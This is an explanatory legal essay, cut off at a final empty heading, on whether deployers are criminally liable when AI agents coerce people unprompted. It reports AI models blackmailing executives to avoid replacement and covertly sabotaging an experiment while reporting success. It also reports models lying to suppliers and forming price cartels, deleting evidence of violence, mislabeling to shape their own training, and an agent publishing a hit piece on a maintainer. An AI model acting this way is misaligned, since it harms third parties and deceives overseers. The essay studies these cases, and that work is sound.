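# Criminal liability of deployers when AI agents coerce people without being told to

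## What counts as coercion and what a crime requires

Criminal law punishes people who use threats to make others act against their will, usually under the name of extortion, blackmail or coercion. Legislators wrote these offences on the assumption that a human being makes the threat, but an AI agent can also make one. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money, with little human supervision. If an agent threatens somebody during an ordinary job, and nobody told it to, a prosecutor has to work out whether any person or company has committed a crime.

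Suppose a manufacturer tells its purchasing AI agent to cut supplier costs and gives it access to company email so that it can read old negotiations and write to suppliers. The agent finds old emails showing that a sales manager at one supplier is having an affair. It emails him that his wife will hear about the affair unless the supplier lowers its prices. No one at the manufacturer suggested the threat, approved it or saw the email before it was sent.

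The manufacturer is the deployer, the company or person that puts the AI agent to work and sets its task and permissions. Permissions are the accounts, data, tools and funds that the AI agent can use without asking a human. The developer is the company that trained and supplies the underlying model. Sometimes one company is both deployer and developer. The email is a coercive act, meaning a threat or other pressure meant to make someone act, or refrain from acting, against their will. It is also an uninstructed act, because no human ordered, suggested or approved it. It would still be uninstructed if the manufacturer had expressly told the AI agent never to threaten anyone.

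In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for someone else. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the examples of a lawyer, an estate agent and a literary agent, and thinks the word suits AI because a user delegates authority to the software in much the same way. But an AI agent is an agent only in the software engineers' sense. A legal agent, such as an employee, is a person who can commit a crime, and American courts have a settled rule for charging the employer with that crime.

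The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template that influenced thirty-four new state criminal codes between 1962 and 1983, requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act or result that the offence forbids. The mental element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that the offence requires, and the Code ranks four such states. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing director set up the AI agent. She acts with intent, which the Code calls purpose, if she wants the supplier's manager threatened. She acts with knowledge if she is practically certain that the AI agent will threaten him, whether or not she wants it to. She is reckless if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of threats and goes ahead anyway, and negligent if she should have noticed that risk but did not. Recklessness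 and negligence both require a gross departure from proper standards of care. Most coercion offences require a state of mind at the top of this ranking, although the US Constitution requires only recklessness for punishing threats.

The victim may also be able to sue for damages to cover the loss, but a conviction adds punishment. Under the federal computer-crime statute in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, for example, a victim can sue for compensation in some cases, while a convicted defendant also faces a fine and forfeits the proceeds of the offence and any personal property used to commit it. A conviction also condemns the company publicly, and the company can lose its government contracts as a result.

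### The federal offences

Extortion under the Hobbs Act of 1946, codified in the U.S. Code as *Interference with commerce by threats or violence*, carries the heaviest penalties, with a maximum sentence of twenty years. The Act defines extortion as "the obtaining of property from another, with his consent", where the wrongful use of actual or threatened force, violence or fear brings about that consent. The victim "consents" only in the sense of handing the property over under pressure. An attempt is enough, so the manufacturer is no better off legally if the sales manager refuses.

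The offence applies readily to business threats. Private actors can commit it as well as officials, and the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2402. Hobbs Act* says that fear includes fear of economic harm. *Robbery, Extortion, and Bribery in One Place*, a Congressional Research Service report, says that the crime need only affect commerce minimally and that organisations can be defendants. The mental element is harder to satisfy, since the Third Circuit's model jury instructions, *Hobbs Act Extortion and Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 1951)* (2014), cite cases that require the defendant to have acted "knowingly and willfully".

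A second statute, section 875(d) in the U.S. Code's *Interstate communications*, applies to anyone who, intending to extort money or another "thing of value", sends a communication across state or national borders that threatens someone's property or reputation, or threatens to accuse someone of a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A threat to expose an affair is a threat to reputation, so the manufacturer's email qualifies if it crosses a state line on its way to the supplier. According to *Pattern Jury Instructions 18 USC 875(d)* (2017), the main element of the crime is intentionally sending the message. The government does not have to prove that the sender got anything or ever meant to carry out the threat.

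The federal offence called "blackmail" is much narrower. Section 873, also in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers only a demand for money or another valuable thing under a threat to report a violation of federal law, or in exchange for not reporting one. An affair is not a federal crime, so section 873 does not cover the purchasing email. It would apply if the AI agent had found that the sales manager was evading federal tax and had threatened to report him. Prosecutors seldom use the section. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, which publishes federal enforcement statistics, lists two prosecutions under it for fiscal year 2026.

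That leaves extortion by computer, section 1030(a)(7), which carries a maximum of five years for a first offence and ten for a repeat. The Ninth Circuit's *Threatening to Damage a Computer (18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(7))* (2019), another model instruction, requires an intent to extort and one of several links to a computer. The threat may be to damage a computer, to take information from it without authorisation, or to reveal information already obtained that way, or the demand may relate to damage already done in order to extort. Sending the threat by computer is not enough by itself. In the example, the manufacturer had given the AI agent the mail archive to read, so its access to the messages was authorised and the section does not apply. It would apply if the AI agent had broken into the supplier's mail server and found the same messages there. The permissions that a deployer grants can therefore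 determine which offence applies.

### Why the object of the demand matters

All four federal offences involve a demand for something of value, and courts have had to decide what counts. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), whose facts are close to those of the purchasing agent's email. Giridhar Sekhar was a managing partner of an investment firm that wanted money from New York's public pension fund. The general counsel to the fund's trustee had recommended against investing. The lawyer then received anonymous emails threatening to tell his wife, government officials and the press about his alleged affair unless he changed his recommendation. Investigators traced some of the emails to Sekhar's home computer, and a jury convicted him of attempted extortion under the Hobbs Act.

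All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Scalia, writing for six of them, reasoned that to obtain property the extortionist must acquire something that the victim gives up, so the property must be transferable, and a lawyer's recommendation is not. The government argued that the lawyer had an intangible property right to give disinterested advice, but Sekhar was plainly trying to coerce the lawyer into making a particular recommendation, not to acquire that right for himself. Scalia also relied on the history of the statute. Congress had copied its definition of extortion almost word for word from New York's penal code but left out the code's separate, lesser offence of coercion. The other three justices voted to reverse because, in their view, an internal recommendation is not property at all.

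The purchasing agent's demand is more clearly a demand for property than Sekhar's was. If the supplier lowers its prices, the manufacturer gets goods for less money than the supplier would otherwise have accepted, and goods and money certainly change hands. But the goods and money belong to the supplier, while the threat is aimed at its employee. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court said it "may well be proper" to charge someone who gets a company's funds by threatening the company's agent, but it did not decide the point because the government had not charged Sekhar that way.

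Small changes in the facts would matter a good deal. If the AI agent had demanded a refund on old invoices, the property would be cash, and the case would be about as simple as these cases get. If the sales manager could only recommend a discount to his superiors, the defence would say that the AI agent wanted a recommendation, as Sekhar did. The wording of the charge matters too. Sekhar ultimately wanted an investment of money, but the verdict form listed three descriptions of the property, and the jurors ticked only the recommendation.

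In a case with a different demand, the manufacturer decides to replace the AI agent with a rival product. The AI agent has found similar messages about the company's own IT manager and threatens to expose her unless she cancels the replacement. She would hand over nothing and would only refrain from doing something she is entitled to do. Under *Sekhar*, such a threat is not Hobbs Act extortion. The government had tried to distinguish forcing someone to act from forcing someone not to act, but Scalia called the distinction "nonsensical" because both are coercion.

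Section 875(d) is less clear. The *Pattern Jury Instructions 18 USC 875(d)* define a "thing of value" as anything that has value to the defendant, tangible or not, which sounds wide enough to include staying switched on. But Sekhar had also been convicted under section 875(d), and both sides in his case accepted that the Hobbs Act's definition of extortion governed those counts too. The Court expressed no opinion on whether they were right. The phrase "value to the defendant" raises another problem, because the only possible defendant in the example is the manufacturer or someone who works there, and the manufacturer wanted the AI agent gone.

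English law reaches a similar result under different rules. Under *Theft Act 1968, Section 21* (1968), a person commits blackmail by making an unwarranted demand with menaces, aiming at a gain for themselves or anyone else, or a loss to another person. The maximum sentence is fourteen years. The blackmailer can demand any act or omission, but *Theft Act 1968, Section 34* (1968) confines gain and loss to money or other property. Gain includes keeping what one has, and loss includes not getting what one might have got, which covers a supplier's lost margin. The price threat is therefore blackmail if a human makes it. For the shutdown threat, a prosecutor would have to identify a gain or loss of money or property, perhaps the sale that the rival vendor loses, and prove that whoever made the demand intended it. That argument looks strained when the point of the demand was to keep a program running.

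Offences of general coercion have no such limit. Many American states, including New Jersey, modelled theirs on section 212.5 of the Model Penal Code. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Criminal coercion* (2024) covers anyone who makes one of a list of threats with the purpose of unlawfully restricting another person's freedom to act or not to act. The list includes threats to expose a secret that would tend to subject a person to hatred. The model jury charge in the New Jersey Courts' *Criminal Coercion* has only two elements, the threat and the purpose, and neither involves property. The N.Y. Penal Law's *Coercion in the third degree* also requires the offender to compel or induce the victim, by instilling fear, to do or not do something. On that wording, a threat that the victim ignores would be at most an attempt, whereas in New Jersey the threat itself completes the crime.

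Leaving aside who made them, the two threats compare as follows.

| Offence | What the demand must seek | Threat to get lower prices | Threat to avoid replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs Act extortion | Property that can change hands | Probably fits | Does not fit |
| Section 875(d), interstate threats | Money or another thing of value | Probably fits | Uncertain |
| Section 873, federal blackmail | Money or another valuable thing, under threat of reporting a federal offence | Does not fit | Does not fit |
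| Section 1030(a)(7), extortion by computer | Money or another thing of value, with a link to computer damage or intrusion | Fits only if the AI agent got the messages without authorisation | Uncertain even then |
| Criminal coercion, New Jersey | Any act or omission | Fits | Fits |
| Blackmail, England | Any act or omission, if the aim is gain or loss in money or property | Fits | Doubtful |

A threat made for the deployer's profit thus falls under more offences, and more serious ones, than a threat an AI agent makes to keep itself running. This helps prosecutors who want to charge a company, since a company is more plausibly answerable for pressure that would have made it money. Where there is no general coercion offence, a threat made to avoid shutdown may break no coercion law, whoever makes it.

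### An act without a defendant

If prosecutors in New Jersey and England both wanted to bring charges over the price threat, they would have little trouble with the conduct element. The threat was sent, and the New Jersey offence requires no further conduct. In England, defence counsel in *Pogmore, R. v* relied on a 1971 House of Lords decision to argue that the conduct element of blackmail is complete when the email is sent. On that view, nothing the sales manager does afterwards affects whether the conduct element is met.

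The AI agent wrote the email, but a prosecutor would have trouble charging it. Krook says it lacks legal personhood, the legal capacity to act, and a mind that could be guilty. Current law treats it as software or property. On the capacity to act, the Model Penal Code defines an "act" as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary", which rules out a defendant with no body. Corporations have no bodies either, but they have employees who do. Of the federal statutes discussed here, the computer crime statute has the widest definition of a person, which ends with the words "legal or other entity". A lawyer could argue that an AI agent is an "other entity", but that reading fits poorly with the rest of the section, where the punishments are fines, imprisonment and forfeiture. An AI agent has no money, liberty or property to lose. A court therefore does not need to settle whether an AI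 model can intend anything, because it could not sentence the agent even if logs showed it planning to frighten the sales manager.

The law can convict a person who commits a crime through someone who is blameless. Krook describes the old English case of *Saunders & Archer*, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. Lawyers call the person in the wife's position an innocent agent. By the same logic, if the purchasing director had told the AI agent to threaten the sales manager, she would be the blackmailer and the AI agent would be her tool. But the doctrine requires a guilty person behind the innocent agent, and there isn't one when the AI agent makes the threat without being told to. The purchasing director wanted lower prices, the engineer who connected the mailbox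 wanted the connection to work, and the developer had sold the manufacturer a general-purpose model and had never heard of the supplier.

The mental element of blackmail in English law fits AI agents badly. A demand with menaces is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that he has reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it. A human buyer might believe that his company deserved a discount, but he would struggle to persuade a jury that he thought threatening to expose an affair was a proper way to get one. In the example, no person made the demand, so the jury has no belief to examine.

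If the purchasing director reads the email the next morning and writes to the supplier herself to press the demand, she makes her own demand with the necessary intent, and this becomes an ordinary coercion case. If she learns of the threat only after the supplier has cut its prices, and she quietly keeps the discount, her position is less clear. Her knowledge came too late to supply the mental element for the email itself.

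Charging the manufacturer does not obviously help. A company has no mind apart from the people in it, so courts attribute to it the state of mind of one or more of them. American law can hold companies liable for their employees' crimes, but here no employee has committed one.

Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. By Krook's account, Matthias started from the ordinary rule that manufacturers answer for defects in their products, which is fair because they can foresee and control what the products do. A machine that behaves in ways its maker cannot foresee weakens both conditions, so society must either ban the machine or accept that sometimes no one is responsible for what it does. Krook applies this to a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme.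 In Krook's analysis, neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the AI agent that set up the scheme cannot be liable. That leaves any humans the agent hired, whose liability depends on what they knew.

Krook's argument is hard to fault for crimes that require intent, but it may seem to prove more about criminal law in general than it does. Krook excuses the developer because it did not foresee the behaviour, and what a person can foresee changes with the evidence. Krook himself cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair. A deployer who has read about that experiment and still gives an AI agent the company's mailbox does not intend to blackmail anyone, but can no longer say that the idea had never occurred to them. Recklessness and negligence are the mental elements that fit such a person. Krook's proposals go further and would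 hold users strictly liable, without proof of any mental element, for risks that are common knowledge. Both approaches depend on how likely an AI agent is to do what the purchasing agent did, and on who knew how likely it was.

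## Experiments on agents that coerce without being told to

The best-known evidence that an AI agent may threaten people on its own initiative comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), the researchers placed a model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The model could learn from them that an executive was having an affair, and that the company either planned to replace it with an AI agent that had different goals or was changing its strategy. Nobody suggested using the affair, but in numerous cases the model acted to protect its original goal, sometimes by blackmail. In a more extreme scenario, which the researchers called highly improbable, an executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the model often failed to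 report the emergency.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs in some scenarios, according to Anthropic figures listed in CalcSnippets (2026). Like the threat to the IT manager in the previous section, a threat made to avoid replacement fits few of the extortion offences.

Anthropic has since changed how it trains its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes, and CalcSnippets gives the main results. One method lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when Anthropic rewrote the training responses to include reasoning about values and ethics. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing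 in tests and had perfect scores on the agentic misalignment evaluations.

A deployer accused of ignoring the risk would cite those low blackmail scores, but they don't show that a model behaves well in situations unlike the test. Anthropic's researchers, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, explain that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its near-zero blackmail rate through training on synthetic "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A low score on the blackmail test is therefore stronger evidence of good behavior if the developer didn't train the model on similar tests.

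### Acting against the deployer's wishes

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures. They treated a real incident as a warning sign. In it, an AI agent published an attack on a maintainer of the matplotlib software library to make him reverse a decision. To build a scenario, they invented a workplace, had an auditing program play it out with the model under test, and revised it until something interesting happened. They then ran the final version 20 times on each model and used another model, GPT-5.5, to sort the transcripts into categories.

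In one scenario, an AI agent working for an AI company's research team had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead restricted its right to post in the discussion channel and told it the decision was final. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably just restart it. Instead, it planted a file of zeros where the program expected real data, so the experiment ran without doing anything, and reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked about it directly.

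Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open defiance was far more common. Every model interfered without authorisation and told the team about it at least twice, for a total of 88 of the 240 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 13 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 11 times. Disclosure matters a lot to a deployer in practice because staff who know what the agent has done can reverse it. It would help less with a threat, because a purchasing agent that reports its own blackmail email to the purchasing director has already sent it.

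The same model can also fail in opposite directions. In another scenario, a startup founder who was closing his company had paid himself $35,000, and he asked his AI agent to send investors notices with a figure that left the payment out. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and then removed the payment from a company spreadsheet at his request. In another, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud and sent its findings to a lawyer. It then warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions. A deployer who had seen only the first run would have had no reason to expect the second.

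Lynch and colleagues also mention a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. This is coercion in the ordinary sense, but it is easier to prosecute because there is a human blackmailer to charge.

### Misconduct for profit

Other researchers have tested AI agents whose only task is to make money, which is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports on an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. The findings match those of a study that Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously* attributes to New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement in May 2026, so the two are very probably the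 same study.

Soltes and Jung had 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and handle complaints. In some experiments, four agents shared a market and could email one another. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor forbade cutting corners. Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Some agents fixed prices, and three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed price.

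The simulation also charged agents for the text they generated, so deliberating cost them money. According to Soltes, some agents responded by dismissing most refund requests, often without reading them. This matters to deployers because a seemingly harmless cost control made the agents treat customers worse. Harvard's account gives no rates, so it is unclear whether most of the 20 models did this or only a few.

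The experiment that came closest to coercion was in July 2026, when Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 compete against two rival models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the instruction was simply to make more money than the other models. Opus 5 won with a record average balance of $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers about rival offers and put threats in business emails. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, also reported threats. Whether a human who wrote the same emails would have committed a crime depends on what exactly Opus 5 threatened, since threatening to buy elsewhere is ordinary bargaining but threatening to reveal a supplier's affair to his wife is not.

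Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three new models, each in six solo runs of the business and all together in four competitive games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. A prosecutor would want much the same proof to show that a human buyer had lied.

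A model that behaves well in one simulation may not do so in another. Andon Labs reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model, never lied in the vending business. But in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, two GPT-6 Astra agents with revenue targets sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at about 60 times the market price so that each could book $30,000 of revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second firm, it never accepted such a trade, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs. The outcome therefore depended on the agent's target and its trading partner, and a developer can't know either when it sells the model.

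In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. They found that the need to recover losses can change which tools an agent picks and how often, and that the tools available to a struggling agent are often harmful. This suggests that a deployer should watch an agent most closely when it is missing its targets, although *Claude Coke* is a position paper and its simulated shops differ greatly from a real purchasing department.

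### Prohibitions and orders

A deployer's obvious precaution is to tell the AI agent what it must not do. How well this works seems to depend on what the instruction conflicts with.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on coding tasks in which the required test contradicted the written specification. The original instruction mentioned both but did not say which took priority. Five models cheated, in 88% of the matching runs overall, while two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. Once the instruction made the priority clear, none of the five cheated, even under pressure. On these tasks, at least, the cheating came from an ambiguity that the person giving the instruction could have removed in a sentence.

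The results of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) are less encouraging. The study tested whether twelve models would follow rules in simulated procurement, the purchasing agent's own line of work. Putting a rule in an agent's standing instructions did not ensure compliance. A manager's authorisation overrode the rule entirely, and urgency was enough to make every model break it. None of the models was reliable enough to deploy. The two results are compatible, since clarifying which of two instructions takes priority is easier than getting an agent to keep to a rule when a manager or a financial incentive pushes the other way. A sentence forbidding threats is easy to add, and a deployer would look careless without it, but the procurement results suggest that it cannot be the only safeguard.

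In Rivasseau's own experiment, the deployer's chief executive wanted the crime committed. Rivasseau told models that they worked for a cryptocurrency firm, that their primary goal was to keep it profitable, and that they should monitor staff messages, which they could delete to protect the firm from civil or criminal liability. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud and planned to report it to federal investigators. The chief executive invited him down to the basement, and the employee then wrote that he was stuck there, bleeding. The chief executive told the AI agent that the man had been taken care of permanently and asked it to delete everything he had sent that day.

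Rivasseau ran this ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026 and classified the 160 responses by hand. The models deleted evidence in 105 of them. Seven models did so every time, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large. Four never did, and one, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. In 85 of the 105 deletions, the model wrote, before complying, that it was looking at evidence of fraud or violence.

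The chief executive ordered these deletions, so they are not uninstructed acts. He would be guilty of whatever crime the destruction of evidence amounted to, with the AI agent as his innocent agent. A human employee given the same order might refuse or call the police, and a company that replaces such employees with AI agents may lose that check without noticing. The experiment does not measure how often an agent would destroy evidence without being asked.

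### What the experiments can prove in court

A jury cannot learn from these experiments how often AI agents threaten people in real use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and often fitted the details to particular models, so their rates are evidence that a behaviour recurs in a given situation but reveal little about how often that situation arises. Their samples are also small, and they report 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way of showing how far a rate might move if someone repeated the test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 covert acts in 20 runs, the interval is about 34% to 74%. For a model with none in 20, the upper limit is about 16% (z²/(n + z²), where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96), so a deployer learns rather little from seeing no threats in 20 tests of its own.

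A low rate of threats may not reassure a deployer whose agents conduct many negotiations either. If an AI agent has a chance p of making a threat in each negotiation and the negotiations are independent, the chance of at least one threat in n negotiations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand and n is 2,000, that chance is about 86%.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. Rivasseau asked his four best-behaved models whether they were in a test. Claude Sonnet 4 answered yes every time and GPT-5.2 seven times out of ten, but the question itself probably prompted those answers. Test awareness could make the published rates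 too low or too high, and nobody knows which.

The experiments are much better evidence of foreseeability, which does not require a precise rate. After June 2025 it was public knowledge that a model with access to company email might use an affair as leverage. By August, DLA Piper, a large law firm, had written about the risk in *Agentic misalignment* (2025) and recommended structural, procedural and technical safeguards. A manufacturer that connected an AI agent to its mail archive in 2026 could have found this out in an afternoon. A prosecutor would have to prove separately, from briefings, emails or the company's own tests, that someone there actually knew of the risk. That would be harder if different employees each knew only part of it.

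Defence counsel would reply that no experiment matches the purchasing agent's email. In the blackmail tests, models made threats to protect themselves or their goals. In the business simulations, they worked for profit but mostly lied and colluded rather than making threats. The threats by Opus 5 come closest to coercion for profit, but they happened in a game between vending machines. This reply seems weak where the deployer used a model with a published record of blackmail, since the manufacturer needed only to foresee that the agent might misuse private messages, whatever its reasons. It is much stronger for a recent Claude model with a perfect score on the blackmail tests, unless the manufacturer had seen other warnings.

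Prosecutors would also want the AI agent's reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. Soltes thinks such logs can sometimes be read as resembling *mens rea*, and Forkast goes further and claims that the traces showed agents "developing internal intent". This is of limited use to a criminal court because any such intent would belong to the AI agent, which cannot be a defendant.

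A reasoning trace may not give the real reason for an act, so Lynch and colleagues treat traces cautiously. Some traces look like excuses. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, one model edited a file it had been told to leave alone, reasoning that the instruction was "there for the normal case". Andon Labs argues in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models whose training rewarded bad behaviour rationalise it to themselves. A trace can also repeat the prompt. Rivasseau noticed one model reasoning that deletion would protect the firm from liability, added that purpose to the instructions, and then got very clear reasoning about liability from the models.

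An experiment can sometimes check whether the reason given in a trace is real. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. In every transcript, that other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to the opposite label, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. In traces from several Claude models, the stated reason had been the effect on training. Changing the effect changed the answers, which is good evidence that the reason was real. An expert witness could test the purchasing agent the same way by rerunning the negotiation without the savings target and counting the threats. That would require the manufacturer's logs and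 a working copy of the same model version, and it would show what the model tends to do but not why it sent one particular email.

The trace may be more useful as evidence about the humans. Suppose that the purchasing agent had twice before written that it might mention the affair and then decided against it, and that the purchasing director had opened those logs. Whether the trace faithfully recorded the model's reasons would matter little, because she had read that her AI agent was considering blackmail and had left it connected to the mailbox.

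## Incidents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him. Lynch and colleagues treated the incident as a warning sign. Among documented incidents with AI agents in ordinary use, this one seems closest to uninstructed coercion, although it is doubtful that the agent made a threat.

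More serious incidents came to light in the summer and autumn. AI agents broke into real companies' systems, tried to deceive programmers and sent police a false tip about a murder. Nobody had asked for these acts, and a human who did the same things could face prosecution. They therefore raise the same problem as the purchasing agent's email, although they were not extortion or blackmail.

### The attack on the matplotlib maintainer

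The person who deployed MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous AI agent could contribute to open-source software. He had told the agent to look for projects, write code, submit it and check for mentions of itself on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. After that he gave it very little guidance, and his typical messages were "What code did you fix?" and "Respond how you want."

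The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on personal computers. Each OpenClaw agent has a personality file called SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, and not to stand down when it was right or let anyone bully it. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained an instruction not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file doesn't mention attacking people who reject the agent's code. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

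The operator may not have written the whole file. The file contained an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator has said he does not know which model added or changed some of the lines, including the one about not standing down. A prosecutor who wanted to present the file as the operator's instructions would need to see its earlier versions.

The agent had an isolated virtual machine and its own accounts, so unlike the purchasing agent, it could not read anyone's private email. But it could publish anything under its own name without approval. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. That suggests he wanted to avoid scrutiny, though it is hardly evidence that he expected an attack on anyone.

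Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, described how the dispute began. The agent had responded to a request for a small speed improvement, which the maintainers had labelled as a good first task. When Shambaugh closed its submission, the agent replied with a link to the article. Shambaugh gives his own account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. He regarded the rejection as routine because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to stand behind every contribution. In the article, the agent accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had gone through his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite and searched the internet for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. In a second article, it listed the lessons it had learned,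 including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later apologised and continued submitting code to other projects.

The operator claims that he neither started the article nor read it before publication. He says that when the agent told him about negative feedback, he replied only that it should act more professionally. If that exchange came before the article, he had already noticed a problem with the agent's conduct. If it came afterwards, it only shows how little he did about the problem. He then let the agent run for another six days. The article was already online by then, but the delay would have mattered a great deal if the agent had attacked a second maintainer in that time.

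All of this depends on the word of an anonymous man with an obvious interest in denying that he ordered the attack. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh set out two possibilities in a follow-up post. A human might have asked for the article or written retaliation into the personality file, or the agent might have produced it unprompted, perhaps because it took the rejection as an attack on its identity. He later said he believed the operator's account. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical about agents of this kind. It refers to an "alleged AI agent" and points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a huge amount of human activity posing as AI.

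Shambaugh thinks it doesn't matter whether the agent acted autonomously, since personalised harassment has become easy either way. But a criminal case would depend almost entirely on that question. If the operator asked for the article, it is his and the AI agent was his tool; otherwise, nobody intended it. His prompts would probably show whether he asked for it, but only he has the complete set, because he spread the agent's work across several providers.

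### Demand, threat and gain

Shambaugh wrote that an AI had tried to bully its way into people's software, and he linked the incident to blackmail. The article does not fit the legal elements of blackmail or coercion well.

The agent's post made no explicit demand. At the end, the agent asked readers whether they would let "gatekeepers" like Shambaugh decide who could contribute, or would judge code on its merits. Shambaugh took this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. That reading seems fair, since the agent posted the link in reply to the rejection, where he was bound to see it. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the demand was implied.

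A threat would be harder to prove. A threat is a warning of harm to come if the victim does not comply, but MJ Rathbun did the harm first and gave no warning. The prosecutor might argue that the first article was an implied warning of more, and quote "Fight back" from the second. But the agent never told Shambaugh that it would stop if he reopened the submission, or that it would write more if he refused. Without a threat, the conduct is not criminal coercion in New Jersey, and it lacks the "menaces" that English law requires for blackmail.

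There is also no obvious gain. The agent was trying to get a volunteer to approve some code. That approval, like the recommendation in *Sekhar*, is not property, which rules out Hobbs Act extortion and probably English blackmail as well. The operator stood to gain a successful experiment, but this submission would not have given him one, because the maintainers decided in later discussion that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

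The attack still had some effect. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. The Decoder calls the article defamatory. A civil claim for defamation, which compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation, seems to fit the incident better than any coercion offence.

The criminal case would have been much stronger had the agent sent Shambaugh the article privately and promised not to publish it if he accepted the code. That would have been a demand backed by a threat to his reputation, and a general coercion offence might have applied. The operator's conduct would have been the same in both versions, with the same personality file, accounts and lack of supervision. Whether there was a coercive crime for which anyone could try to hold the operator responsible therefore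 depended on a choice by the agent that, by the operator's account, he knew nothing about.

### A maintainer under pressure in a government test

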